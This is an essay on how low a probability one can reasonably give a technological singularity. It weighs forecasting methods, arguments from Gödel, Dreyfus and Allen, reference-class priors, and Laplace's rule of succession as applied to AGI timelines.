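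But the two kinds of confidence are connected when the probability is very low. Suppose you think there is a one in five chance that a much better informed person would put the probability of human-level AI at 0.1 or more. Then your own credence has to be at least 0.2 × 0.1, or 0.02, even if the person would otherwise say zero. So you can't give 0.01 and admit that much doubt. A credence of 0.1 allows much more doubt, including a one in ten chance that the better informed person would say 0.9. This is why Nielsen can reasonably ask someone who says 0.01 what they know that others don't.

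Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a report for a research centre at Georgetown University, proposes a way to state ignorance separately from evidence. If you have seen three sides of a six-sided die, one with a star and two blank, you have evidence of a star for one side in six, evidence against a star for two sides in six, and no evidence about the other three. If you have to give a single probability, you might say 1/3, because a third of the sides you have seen have a star. Lohn suggests asking experts on AI risk how strong the evidence for a catastrophe is, how strong the evidence against it is, and how much they don't know. An expert who says 25 percent might assign 0.25 to evidence for a catastrophe, 0.75 to evidence against it and 0 to ignorance, or might assign 0.001, 0.003 and 0.996.

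Lohn's formula divides the evidence for an event by the total evidence for and against it, so an expert could reach a probability of 0.01 while being 99 percent ignorant. That would be sensible for a die with ten thousand sides if you had looked at a hundred of them at random and found one star, because the sample would tell you roughly what to expect on the rest. Nobody has a random sample of civilisations that tried to build intelligent machines, so someone who gives the singularity a probability of 0.01 needs a different reason. Lohn admits that the method has problems, since different rules for combining experts' answers can give very different or even paradoxical results.

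### The teapot in orbit round Saturn

One of Nielsen's readers, from what they called the "singularity is tosh" camp, worried that his method would make absurd claims respectable by requiring us to give a middling probability to anything we can't rule out. The reader mentioned a teacup in the sky, a version of Bertrand Russell's teapot, which is the standard example of a claim that nobody can disprove or should believe.

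Nielsen thought that a teacup might well have orbited the Earth, since astronauts may take a few personal items with them. He considered it very unlikely, but not as unlikely as one in a million. He thought a very low probability could be justified for a teapot in orbit round Saturn, and said he would rather buy a lottery ticket than bet on one. The teapot would need to have travelled on one of the very few spacecraft that people have sent there. Engineers design these to a tight weight limit, so they would probably notice a teapot before launch, and if not, when the spacecraft adjusted its position on the way.

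So his number for the teapot is low because we know how a teapot could get to Saturn, and we know enough about each part of the journey to be confident that it didn't happen. More generally, ignorance can't justify a middling number here. If it justified 10 percent for a teapot, it would also justify 10 percent for a toaster or a sugar bowl. With five hundred such objects, you would have to expect about fifty of them to be orbiting Saturn.

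Another reader thought Nielsen had it backwards. The less you know, the wider the range should be, so for step A it should run from one in a billion to one minus one in a billion, and then all anyone can say is "well, we'll see". That range might describe what a completely ignorant person can't rule out, but one in a billion is not a reasonable credence for that person. At that credence, a ticket that pays a million dollars if people build human-level AI this century is worth a tenth of a cent, and nobody who admits to knowing nothing about the subject should be willing to sell one at that price.

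A third reader, who worked on AI, made a similar complaint and suggested that the real range might be 0.0001 to 99 percent. In the same comment, this reader gave a "high" probability to a singularity within twenty years, or by 2031. People who think such numbers are meaningless often still have an estimate of their own.

Step A differs from the teapot in several ways. Nobody has ruled out every possible route to human-level AI. Many companies are trying to build it, while nobody is trying to put a teapot round Saturn, and brains show that a physical system can have human-level intelligence. The claim is also much less specific, since any design by any builder in any year of the century would count. A more detailed claim would be more like the teapot. For example, ignorance does not justify assigning a 10 percent chance to the explosion beginning in a particular laboratory in March 2031.

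Step B has less support, because no machine has yet made itself far more intelligent than people. A middling probability for B therefore needs positive reasons to think machines could do this, and "we can't rule it out" is not enough. Nielsen's reader was partly persuaded, and said their "singularity-tosh-coefficient" had gone down. They said it had started high because of the prophetic way people talk about the subject.

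### Whether such probabilities have any basis

A more serious objection is that nobody can justify any of these numbers, high or low. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue this about the probability that AI will cause human extinction. They don't object to such estimates as an academic exercise, and they accept that it can make sense to give probabilities to unique events. But they think a government that restricts what people may do has to be able to explain why, and that a forecaster has only three ways to convince a sceptic.

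The first is induction from past cases. An insurer can estimate your risk of a car accident from the records of similar drivers, and the choice of drivers may not matter much. For extinction by AI, people have tried to use animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people as past cases. Narayanan and Kapoor think we can't learn from any of these whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

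Deduction from a theory can work without past cases. Astronomers have never observed an asteroid impact large enough to threaten humanity, but they have observed thousands of small ones and can work out from these how often a large one should happen. AI has no comparable theory. Some forecasters assume that human-level AI will need about as much computation as the brain, but estimates of the brain's computation are very uncertain and are irrelevant to whether people would keep control.

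That leaves personal judgement, which Narayanan and Kapoor call "feelings dressed up as numbers". In a months-long forecasting tournament in 2022, a high estimate among the AI experts was at least a hundred times a low estimate among the superforecasters. Narayanan and Kapoor show that we can't use past forecasts to find out whom to trust about rare events. Imagine one forecaster who always gives the correct probability, and another who does the same but never goes below 1 percent. The second may overestimate some risks ten-thousandfold, but those risks make up only a hundredth of the questions, and the two forecasters' scores hardly differ on each of them. To be 95 percent sure that the better forecaster would come out ahead, you would need around a hundred million forecasts with one common scoring rule and a trillion with another.

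Much of this also applies to step B, which has no past cases or accepted theory to go on. The argument is weaker for step A. Narayanan and Kapoor think that AI milestones, such as benchmark results or economic effects, can be usefully forecast, and that a good record on some milestones is evidence of skill on others. The combined forecast on the forecasting site Metaculus gave a 96 percent chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with that figure and objected only that the question defined parity by exams in mathematics, physics and computer science, which they thought made it too easy to matter for policy.

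Scoring rare events also becomes much easier as their probabilities rise. With the first scoring rule, the number of forecasts needed is inversely proportional to the fourth power of the floor, so we could detect a forecaster who never went below 10 percent after roughly ten thousand forecasts instead of a hundred million. We can therefore learn something from track records about who is good at distinguishing 10 percent from 1 percent, at least on ordinary questions. Very low estimates of the singularity are the hardest to support with track records, because we can't use them to show that someone is good at distinguishing one in ten thousand from one in a million.

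If nobody has grounds for saying 10 percent, it is hard to see how anyone could have grounds for saying 0.01 percent. Narayanan and Kapoor mostly accept this, and write that even the forecasters' low estimates may be far too high but that "we just can't know for sure". They say they focus on reasons the estimates might be too high because people use high estimates to argue for restrictions, and those who want to restrict others should have to justify it. That may be a good rule for politics, but it doesn't make a low estimate more accurate.

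They also write that restrictions on AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction. One of their readers asked how they could be confident of that if the forecasts are so unreliable. Anyone who wants to do without probabilities faces this difficulty. Nielsen had argued that anyone who gives an opinion on the singularity implies a probability, and the same is true of anyone who acts on one. Suppose a government can spend $1 billion on preparations that will save $50 billion if there is a singularity and nothing if there isn't. On those figures alone, spending the money makes sense only if the probability is above 2 percent. The government doesn't need an exact number, but whatever it decides implies a view on whether the probability is above 2 percent.

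Narayanan and Kapoor would look for policies that help even if the risk is negligible. Nobody has to settle the probability before adopting such policies. Sarma and colleagues similarly recommend treating forecasts as scenarios to prepare for, as defence planners prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is. But preparation costs money, and no government can prepare for everything. A government could refuse to spend the billion dollars for other reasons, such as needing the money for hospitals. If it refuses because it thinks the probability is below 2 percent, however, it should be able to explain that number to the public too.

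## Why a very low probability needs a strong argument

Suppose the government in that example commissions a study, and an expert carefully argues that the probability of a singularity within the century is one in a million. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) point out in *Probing the Improbable* that a number like this is the probability of the event only if the argument behind it is sound. The chance that the expert made a mistake is probably much larger than one in a million.

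Some people give estimates this low. In 2015 the Global Priorities Project, a research group, put a calculator online in which users chose a probability for dangerous superintelligence within a century. The lowest option was 0.01 percent, and several people complained that it was far too high. One of them put the chance of even human-level AI this century at perhaps one in a million or less.

### The probability inside an argument and outside it

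If X is the event, its probability has two parts, one for the case where the argument is sound and one for the case where it is not:

p(X) = p(X|sound) × p(sound) + p(X|unsound) × p(unsound)

Suppose you are 95 percent sure that the expert's argument is sound, and you would give the singularity 5 percent if you learned it wasn't. The case where the argument is sound contributes 0.95 × 0.000001, or about one in a million. The case where it isn't contributes 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25 percent. Your credence should therefore be about 0.25 percent, which is 2,500 times the expert's number and slightly above the 0.2 percent that Nielsen considered the lowest reasonable estimate.

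The expert's number hardly affects the result. If it had been one in a billion, you would still get 0.25 percent, because almost all of that comes from the chance of a mistake. For an overall probability of one in a million, the chance of a mistake would have to be below 1 in 50,000, since 0.05 × 1/50,000 is one in a million. The argument, if sound, would also have to show that a singularity is practically impossible.

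Few arguments are that reliable. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the top ones, and many papers with serious flaws are never retracted. About 11 percent of the statistical results in a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* contained errors, though most were slips in rounding or copying.

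An argument can go wrong in its calculations, its model of the particular case, or its underlying theory. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units and another used metric. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test understood the physics, but their model left out a reaction involving lithium-7, and the bomb yielded 15 megatons instead of the 4 to 8 they had predicted. Lord Kelvin calculated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old, not knowing that radioactivity heats it from within. An argument about the future of AI can fail in any of these ways, and theories of intelligence are much less well tested than nuclear physics was in 1954.

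### What happens if the argument fails

Ord and colleagues developed the formula with particle colliders in mind. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider opened in New York State, physicists considered whether it might create a type of matter that would convert the Earth into more of itself. An influential analysis put the risk below 2 in a billion per year. Its argument had about thirty steps. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error was about 0.3 percent, more than a million times the estimated risk.

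The safety case did contain a flaw, which Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found after the collider had been running for five years. Cosmic rays have been causing similar collisions for billions of years, and physicists had counted the Earth's survival as evidence that such collisions are safe. But people can only live on a planet that has survived, so they would find their own planet intact even if most others had been destroyed. Tegmark and Bostrom corrected for this and still put the risk below one in a trillion per year. A flawed argument can have a true conclusion, so to estimate a risk you need to know both how often arguments fail and how likely the event is when they do.

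This second number can be extremely low, as it may be for a black-hole disaster at the Large Hadron Collider. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of a probability below 10^-40 for such a disaster. Nobody's reasoning is reliable enough to justify that figure. But physicists considered black holes at the collider only because of some speculative theories, and if those theories are wrong, there may be no black holes to worry about. The singularity is different because the reasons to expect it, that brains exist and that companies are trying to build intelligent machines, hold whether or not the sceptic's argument is sound.

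A flaw could also mean that the true probability is even lower than the expert thought, but an estimate of one in a million can fall by at most one in a million, while it can rise by almost 1.

You might also suspect that the formula itself is a mistake. Ord and colleagues consider a reader who is 90 percent sure that it is, and who would take experts' numbers at face value without it. In one of their examples, allowing for errors raises a risk from one in a billion to one in a million. The doubtful reader would still estimate the risk at about one in ten million, a hundred times the original number.

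You can check whether you believe a very low estimate by thinking of a route that the argument for it may have missed. For example, suppose you think there is a 2 percent chance that people will learn to scan a brain in enough detail this century, and a 5 percent chance that they could then run a working copy on a computer. Multiplying these gives step A a probability of one in a thousand from this route alone, so you can't also put step A at one in a million.

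### Evidence of 250,000 to 1

A credence of 20 percent is odds of 1 to 4, and one in a million is odds of 1 to 999,999. To get from 20 percent to one in a million, you need evidence with a Bayes factor of about 250,000 against the singularity. Eighteen independent pieces of evidence would be just enough if each halved the odds.

A single argument is rarely that strong, because people sometimes find bad arguments convincing. Suppose you would certainly have come across a convincing argument against the singularity if it isn't going to happen, but would have had a 1 percent chance of coming across an equally convincing one even if it is. Your argument then divides the odds of a singularity by 100, taking them from 1 to 4 down to 1 to 400, which is again about 0.25 percent.

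No evidence can raise a prior of exactly zero. The statistician Dennis Lindley therefore advised people to reserve probabilities of 0 and 1 for statements that are false or true by logic alone. He called this Cromwell's rule, after Oliver Cromwell, who in 1650 begged the Church of Scotland to "think it possible that you may be mistaken". Lindley would have assigned a small probability, perhaps one in a million, even to the claim that the moon is made of green cheese.

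Someone who gives the singularity a probability of one in a trillion satisfies Cromwell's rule, but still needs the kind of argument that is almost never wrong. The formula is also stricter than Cromwell's rule about proofs. If someone proves that human-level AI is impossible, p(X|sound) is zero, but p(X) stays above zero because the proof may contain a mistake.

Credences near 1 have the same problem. If an argument makes the singularity 99.9999 percent likely, and you trust it at 95 percent and would otherwise say 50 percent, your credence should be 97.5 percent. An overall credence of 99.9999 percent would require the chance of a mistake to be below 1 in 500,000. Mistakes matter much less for middling estimates. An argument for 30 percent that you trust at 95 percent gives you a credence of almost 29 percent if you would otherwise say 5 percent.

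### When very low probabilities are cheap

We are often right to give things tiny probabilities, so this argument may seem to prove too much. If a lottery has a hundred million tickets, yours has a one in a hundred million chance of winning, and you don't need a brilliant argument to show it. Yudkowsky has pointed out that nobody could run lotteries if people couldn't predict events with probabilities below one in a million.

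The formula explains why a very low probability is easy to defend for a lottery ticket. Even if your first argument fails because you misunderstood the lottery or somebody rigged it, you have no reason to think that they rigged it in favour of your ticket, so your chance of winning is still about one in a hundred million. Ord and colleagues make a similar point about the worry that dropping a pencil might destroy the world. Nobody knows of any way it could, and not dropping the pencil seems just as likely to destroy the world.

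Overly specific stories are also easy to reject, such as the earlier example of an explosion that begins in a particular laboratory in March 2031. If the story also includes the day, the room and the machine's first task, there are millions of equally plausible stories and at most one of them can be true, so you can safely give this one a probability of less than one in a million. A sceptic who imagines the singularity as the plot of a particular film is right to find the plot incredible, but that is little reason to doubt the general claim.

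Xu's *Strong Evidence is Common* presents a more difficult challenge. Someone once asked Xu his name, and he said "Mark Xu". At most one person in a million has that name, but afterwards the other person would probably have bet at 20 to 1 that it was on his driving licence. His answer had therefore provided evidence of 20 million to 1. Reading on Wikipedia that a city is the capital of a country, or hearing someone say that they can juggle, is also very strong evidence. Xu suspects that people who work through Bayes' rule explicitly end up with probabilities too close to 50%. If a stranger's introduction can provide evidence of 20 million to 1, requiring evidence of 250,000 to 1 against the singularity seems modest.

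But the evidence in Xu's example only makes an unlikely claim probable. It raises the listener's estimate from one in a million to about 95 percent, which still leaves about a 5 percent chance of being wrong. A sceptic who starts by giving the singularity a 20 percent chance needs to become 99.9999 percent sure that it won't happen.

Marcello Herreshoff made this point in a discussion of Xu's post, and explained why the last part is harder. If one person in a thousand is an identity thief with a perfectly forged licence, checking someone's licence can't make you more than 99.9 percent sure of their name, however many times you check it. Similarly, if you would find an argument convincing whether or not it was sound, it can raise your confidence only to a limit, and rereading the argument won't raise it further.

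The same evidence can also be strong for one claim and weak for another. *Weak evidence is common*, a reply to Xu, gives the example of a person who answers "no" when asked if they are evil. The answer is strong evidence that they speak English, but weak evidence that they aren't evil. Likewise, the failure of an expensive AI project can be strong evidence against one method but very weak evidence about what people will manage in a hundred years.

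This difference doesn't hold everywhere. Someone who knew little about Europe might give Lyon a 20 percent chance of being the capital of France, and could soon be more than 99.9999 percent sure that it isn't. For Lyon to be the capital, maps, newspapers, ministries and millions of French people would all have to be wrong. Plenty of independent evidence can make something that once seemed plausible extremely improbable, but nobody has evidence like that about the technology of the next century.

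A sceptic could instead say that the singularity was never a serious possibility, and start from a probability of one in a million. The sceptic then doesn't need evidence of 250,000 to 1, but does need an argument for starting so low, and that argument may also be flawed.

### Gödel's theorem and the human mind

Some of the best-known arguments against step A are meant to show that no machine could ever match the human mind. Lucas (1961), in *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, based his on a theorem by the logician Kurt Gödel. In any consistent system of formal rules that can handle simple arithmetic, there is a formula that amounts to "this formula cannot be proved in the system". If the system could prove the formula, the formula would be false, and the system would have proved a falsehood. So it can't prove the formula, which means that the formula is true. Lucas then argues as follows:

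1. A machine works by definite rules, so everything it can establish about arithmetic corresponds to a theorem of some formal system.
2. That system has a Gödel formula, which the machine cannot establish.
3. A human being can follow Gödel's reasoning and see that the formula is true.
4. Therefore no machine is a complete model of the human mind.

Engineers could add the missing formula to the machine, but that would make it a different machine with a different Gödel formula.

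The third premise is the weakest. Seeing that the formula is true requires knowing that the system is consistent, and Gödel proved that a consistent system of this kind can't prove its own consistency. If people are such systems, they can't prove theirs. The philosopher Hilary Putnam raised this objection with Lucas before the paper came out. Lucas answered that our inconsistencies are mistakes, which we correct when we notice them, but this doesn't show that our underlying reasoning is consistent.

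The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem* describes several other objections. Paul Benacerraf pointed out that the rules of a human mind might be so complicated that nobody could find the Gödel formula for them. C. H. Whiteley offered the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this formula". Everyone else can see that it is true, but Lucas can't assert it without contradicting himself, so people seem to have the same kind of limitation as machines.

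Even if Lucas is right, his argument hardly changes the probability of step A, so it can't justify a low credence. He accepted that machines might do better than human minds "in nearly all respects", and called the question they couldn't answer niggling. A machine could fail to establish its own Gödel formula and still outdo every scientist and engineer.

The physicist Roger Penrose drew a stronger conclusion in books published in 1989 and 1994. Reducing Suffering's *Replies to the Lucas-Penrose Argument* sets out his version. Suppose that some formal system F captures all my powers of reasoning. I know that I am sound, meaning that I prove only true things, so F is sound, and so is F together with the assumption that I am F. I can then see that the Gödel formula of this larger system is true, but the system can't prove it, so F does not capture all my powers of reasoning. The weakest premise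 is "I know that I am sound", because it seems doubtful that anyone could know this about themselves.

Penrose concluded that consciousness depends on quantum processes, and that explaining it may take a revolution in physics. If he is right, ordinary computers may lack something that human thought needs, which would be a reason to doubt step A. Suppose you give him a 10 percent chance of being right, and you give step A a 5 percent chance if he is right and 50 percent if he is wrong. Your overall credence in step A is then 45.5 percent, only 4.5 points lower than if you were sure he was wrong. Even if his argument made step A impossible, you would have to be 98 percent sure of it to lower your credence to 1 percent.

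AI systems have now solved famous mathematical problems that had been open for decades. Every consistent machine still has a Gödel formula, however good it is at mathematics, so this doesn't refute Lucas, but it shows how little that limitation matters in practice. It is a bigger problem for Penrose, who used mathematical understanding as his main example of something that computation can't reproduce. He could reply that the machines find proofs without understanding them. If so, machines can do a lot of original mathematics without understanding it, and perhaps they can also reach step A without understanding.

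### Skill without rules

In his 1972 book *What Computers Can't Do*, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus criticised AI researchers for assuming that intelligence consists of applying rules to symbols. He thought experienced drivers and chess players see what a situation calls for without working through rules. We also rely on a vast amount of background knowledge about bodies, needs and social life to understand what other people say. Nobody has written all of this knowledge down, and Dreyfus doubted that anyone could.

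This was a good criticism of the AI programs of his time, and attempts to write common sense down as rules made slow progress. As an argument against step A, it also needs the premise that a machine can have common sense only if somebody writes the rules. That premise is its weakest, because a neural network learns from examples by adjusting a very large number of internal connections, without being given the rules. Dreyfus later took neural networks more seriously than the older programs, but doubted that they would generalise as people do without similar bodies and needs.

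In 1972, someone could reasonably have been 95 percent sure that hand-written rules would never produce human-level AI. That would not have justified a probability near 5 percent for step A, because researchers had a century to try other methods. Even a cautious reader of Dreyfus should probably have given step A at least 20 percent.

Today's AI systems can follow vague instructions, explain jokes and keep track of long conversations, and they learned to do so mostly from text. It is hard to argue that a machine needs a body for any of this. The argument is stronger for physical work, where robots are still far behind. Suppose you think there is a 20 percent chance that human-level intelligence requires a humanlike body, and you give step A a probability of 30 percent if it does and 80 percent if it doesn't. Your overall probability for step A is then 70 percent.

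### The complexity brake

Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and the computer scientist Mark Greaves made a more modest claim in 2011, in reply to the inventor Ray Kurzweil's prediction of a singularity by 2045. In a passage quoted in *Existential risk from AI*, they accept that a singularity "might one day occur" but expect it to be "a very long time coming".

AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near* breaks Allen and Greaves's argument into steps. Faster hardware is not enough for human-level AI, which also needs the right software. To get that software, people would have to understand the brain in detail, copy a brain, or create something equivalent from scratch. Allen and Greaves thought all three were unlikely by 2045.

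Their main reason was what they called the "complexity brake". In a passage quoted in Kling's *The Complexity Brake*, they write that as researchers understand a natural system more deeply, they need more specialised knowledge and more complicated theories. Every structure in the brain has evolved to do a particular job, so there are few shortcuts, and progress should get harder as it goes on.

The weakest premise is that people have to understand intelligence before they can build it. Cannon (2011), in *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand*, replied that scanning lets us simulate systems we don't understand. Allen and Greaves's answer was that a scan shows the parts of a brain but not how each part behaves. They said less about building intelligence from scratch, claiming only that AI research was far from doing so and wasn't speeding up. AI Impacts found too little evidence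 in their essay to judge this claim, and noted that you can't tell from slow progress towards a distant goal whether you will reach it by a particular date.

Suppose that in 2011 you thought the argument was 70 percent likely to be sound, and gave human-level AI by 2045 a 3 percent chance if the argument was sound and a 40 percent chance if it wasn't. Your overall probability would have been about 14 percent. That is a respectable sceptical position, but it covers only 34 years, and the argument doesn't support such a low number over a century.

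Since then, developers have made a lot of progress by building AI from scratch. They train systems on text, code and problems with checkable answers, without a detailed theory of the brain, and still understand only part of what goes on inside them. Suppose that AI as good as today's had a 5 percent chance of existing by 2026 if Allen and Greaves were right, and a 40 percent chance if they were wrong. That is a Bayes factor of 8 against their argument, which would reduce 70 percent confidence in it to about 23 percent. The brake may still be real in neuroscience, and it could yet slow AI down before step A is complete. The related worry that AI research has diminishing returns applies mainly to step B.

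### Whether the arguments add up

Several imperfect arguments can justify a very low probability if they are independent, because they would all have to fail for the conclusion to be wrong. Ord and colleagues give the example of Giddings and Mangano's safety analysis of the Large Hadron Collider. It first argues from several theories that any tiny black holes the collider made would evaporate almost at once. If they didn't, they would probably keep their electric charge, and then we would already know from cosmic rays that they are harmless. If they were stable and neutral, any that could swallow the Earth quickly would also have destroyed white dwarfs and neutron stars that astronomers can still see.

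If there were four independent arguments against step A, each with a 10 percent chance of failing, the chance of all four failing would be 1 in 10,000. Someone who would otherwise give step A a 50 percent chance could then defend a credence of 1 in 20,000.

The actual arguments are much weaker. Lucas's hardly affects step A even if it is sound, so we can leave it out. Suppose you give Penrose a 10 percent chance of being right, and the argument from the body and the complexity brake 20 percent each. Suppose also that any one of them would make human-level AI impossible this century, which is more than Allen and Greaves claimed. If they are independent, the chance that all three fail is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 58 percent. If you would give step A 80 percent in that case, your overall credence in it is 46 percent. To bring that down to 1 percent, you would need another independent argument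 with only about a 1 in 46 chance of being wrong.

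## Where to start: prior probabilities and the burden of proof

A sceptic doesn't have to show that human-level AI is impossible. It may be enough to say that the singularity is an extraordinary claim, and that the people who make such a claim have to supply the evidence. This is probably the best general case for a very low estimate, because it doesn't depend on any theory of the mind. It has three premises:

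- Before anyone looks at the evidence, the singularity is extremely improbable.
- A claim that starts out extremely improbable needs extremely strong evidence to become even moderately probable.
- The evidence for the singularity consists of trends, analogies and informal arguments, which are not that strong.

If all three are true, the singularity remains very improbable, and the sceptic can wait for better evidence.

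The premise about how much evidence a claim needs follows from arithmetic. Raising a probability from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10 takes evidence with a Bayes factor of about 11,000, while raising it from 1 in 50 takes a factor of about 5. Trends and informal arguments could reasonably provide a factor of 5, but hardly anyone would say they provide 11,000. So whether the evidence is strong enough depends almost entirely on the prior probability you start from.

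"Extraordinary" therefore has to mean improbable, not just strange or important. Karnofsky (2021), in *Forecasting transformative AI*, admits that his own first reaction to such forecasts was that they were too wild. He suggests that this reaction usually comes from looking at a claim in a simple way that makes it seem very unlikely. For example, if a founder says that their startup will be the next Google, you can reply that there are a great many startups and almost none of them become Google. To make the same reply about the singularity, a sceptic has to identify a large group of comparable claims, almost none of which came true.

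### Failed prophecies and past jumps in growth

One candidate for a reference class is the many past predictions that the world was about to change completely. In Scientific American's *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, the science journalist John Horgan compares Yudkowsky's beliefs about machines with a geneticist's belief that Jesus rose from the dead. If you group the singularity with hundreds of religious prophecies that all failed, you will give it a probability well under 1 percent.

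But most of those prophecies came from revelation, and nobody was building what they predicted. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) describes a failed prediction that should worry enthusiasts more, because it had data and a mechanism behind it. The historian Henry Adams noticed in 1904 that coal extraction kept doubling and concluded that technology as a whole was accelerating in the same way. In 1909 he predicted that progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest.

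AI also has its own record of hype, but it may include fewer failed forecasts than people think. According to a review by Open Philanthropy that Karnofsky quotes, hopes for human-level AI were highest between 1956 and 1973, and few experts discussed it as a medium-term possibility after that. The boom of the early 1980s was mostly about "expert systems", programs for narrow commercial tasks. This history is closer to one wave of failed forecasts of human-level AI than to a long series. People who predict that a trend will soon level off make mistakes too. Theodore Modis, a prominent critic of Kurzweil, suggested in 2005 that internet use would settle at around 72 percent, but Fisher and Severini put current use in the United States at about 92 percent.

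An enthusiast would choose a different reference class, past jumps in the rate of economic growth. The world economy has grown more in the last two centuries than in all earlier history. If you count farming and industry as the only two jumps in the last ten thousand years, the rate is about 2 percent per century. But neither jump involved machines that improved themselves, so this rate is a starting point for the probability of a transformed world, not of the whole chain of A, B and C. Growth has also been fairly steady for about two hundred years, and Karnofsky considers this a reasonable ground for doubting that a transformation is very close.

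There is no rule for choosing the correct class, but if you are unsure, you can average the probabilities they imply. If you give equal weight to a class that implies 1 in 10,000 and one that implies 2 percent, the average is about 1 percent, and it would hardly change if the lower figure were one in a million. A sceptic who wants to start much lower has to be almost certain that the growth jumps are irrelevant.

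### The most influential century

The philosopher William MacAskill gives a reason to start with a very low prior that doesn't rely on failed predictions. Civilisation might last for an enormous number of centuries, and only one of them can be the most influential. *Are we living at the most influential time in history?* (MacAskill 2019) defines the most influential time as the one when you would most like to give extra resources to someone who wants to improve the long-run future and has to spend them immediately.

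MacAskill's rough calculation assumes a 0.01 percent chance that civilisation will survive for a trillion years. That alone gives an expected future of a million centuries, so the chance that ours is the most influential is about 1 in a million. If only the first tenth of those centuries are candidates, it is 1 in 100,000. He then asks how much the evidence could raise this. Many past generations, such as those who lived through the Reformation or the world wars, could have thought they were living at the decisive moment. If even one century in a hundred looks decisive to the people in it, ours looking decisive has a Bayes factor of at most 100, which raises 1 in 100,000 only to about 1 in 1,000.

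MacAskill also thinks that such a conclusion should make us suspicious of our own reasoning. Any given order of a shuffled pack of cards has a probability of about 1 in 10^68, yet we believe people who tell us what they were dealt. If someone deals the whole pack in perfect order, however, we suspect that nobody shuffled it. He thinks "I live in the most important century ever" is like the perfect order, because bad reasoning would easily produce it. After allowing for several ways our time is unusual, he put the probability between 0.1 and 1 percent, an estimate he called made-up and unstable.

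This is a claim about influence, but it limits the probability of a singularity if the two are connected. Suppose a singularity this century would have an even chance of making this the most influential century. The singularity can then be at most twice as probable as the claim about influence, so MacAskill's figures would cap it at between 0.2 and 2 percent. The lower figure equals Nielsen's floor. The cap disappears if people could do little to affect a singularity, because it would then do little to make the century influential. The cap also depends on a long future. MacAskill later restated his prior as 1/n if civilisation lasts for n centuries, and a singularity that ended in extinction would make n much smaller.

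Toby Ord, replying under MacAskill's post, agreed that the evidence probably couldn't overcome such a low prior, but thought the prior was wrong. Some decisive events, such as extinction, can happen only once, so if each century has the same unknown chance of such an event, early centuries are much more likely than late ones to contain it. Our species has existed for about 2,000 centuries, and if no such event happened in any of them, the chance for the next century is about 1 in 2,000. Ord would measure time in human lives instead of years. About a twentieth of the people who have ever lived are alive now, which raises the chance to about 5 percent, or 2.5 percent with a slightly different prior.

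MacAskill objected that the same method gives silly answers to similar questions. The first person who ever lived would have to assign a 50 percent chance to being the strongest person ever, even if they knew that billions would follow. Ord answered that he would not use the method for questions like that, where being first doesn't stop someone later from being stronger. He added that MacAskill's prior seems to make extinction in the next century almost impossible, which is too strong a conclusion to draw from counting centuries.

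Ord's method fits the singularity better, because the singularity either happens for the first time or doesn't happen at all, while calling a century "most influential" compares it with every other century. MacAskill pointed out that he and Ord were discussing different claims. But Ord's 5 percent covers every kind of decisive event, including nuclear war and engineered pandemics, so only part of it could apply to AI.

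MacAskill later published a revised version of the argument, *Are we living at the hinge of history?* (2022). In *The Hinge of History Hypothesis*, Mogensen (2022) criticised its two main arguments and found its definition of influence ambiguous. The revised version gives no numbers for the prior or the final probability, an omission criticised in *Some initial thoughts on "Are We Living At The Hinge Of History"?* This makes it hard to use as a reason for a particular low estimate.

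### Sixty-four years without success

Ord's 1 in 2,000 comes from the rule of succession, which the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace illustrated with the sunrise. Imagine that you know nothing about the sun except that it has risen every day so far. Laplace assumed that it has the same unknown chance of rising each day, and that before the first day every value of this chance from 0 to 1 is equally likely. For an event that has failed to happen in n trials, the same assumptions give

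p(success on the next trial) = 1/(n + 2)

This is the fraction of successes in the record after adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure.

Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a report for Open Philanthropy, applied the rule to AGI, meaning programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a human and at no greater cost. AI research began as a field in 1956, so by the end of 2020 it had gone 64 years without producing AGI. The chance of success in the next year was therefore 1/66. To find the chance of success by the end of 2036, you multiply the chances of failure in each of the sixteen years:

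65/66 × 66/67 × … × 80/81 = 65/81, or about 0.80

That leaves a 20 percent chance of AGI by 2036.

Davidson thinks this number is too high because the rule gives a 1/2 chance of success before any trials. Someone who used it in 1956 would have assigned a 50 percent chance to AGI within a year and 94 percent within sixteen years. So Davidson replaced the 1/2 with a more believable chance of success in the first year. If that chance is 1/X, the chance after n failures becomes 1/(X + n), and there is roughly an even chance of success within the first X years.

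Davidson chose X by considering how often people achieve comparable things, such as ambitious but feasible technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build. He favoured values from 100 to 1,000. With X at 300, the chance of AGI by 2036 is 16/379, or about 4 percent. The chance is higher if you count researchers' working time or computing power instead of calendar years, because both have been growing so fast that the next few years will contain a large share of all the effort ever made. After combining these versions and allowing for a chance that AGI is impossible, Davidson's best guess was 8 percent by 2036 (range 1 to 18 percent) and 20 percent by 2100 (range 5 to 35 percent).

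These results help the sceptic in one way. Nielsen would not go below 10 percent for step A, but Davidson's range for 2100 goes down to 5 percent. Someone who knew only how long and how hard researchers had been trying could defend that figure. Combined with Nielsen's lowest figures for the other two steps, it would give a 0.1 percent probability of a singularity, half of Nielsen's lowest estimate.

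Decades of unmet promises count against AGI, as sceptics say, but only weakly. In Davidson's model, a probability below about 5 percent by 2036 has to come mainly from a belief, held before anyone had tried, that the problem would take hundreds or thousands of years. The six years since 2020 lower the yearly chance of AGI only from 1 in 364 to 1 in 370.

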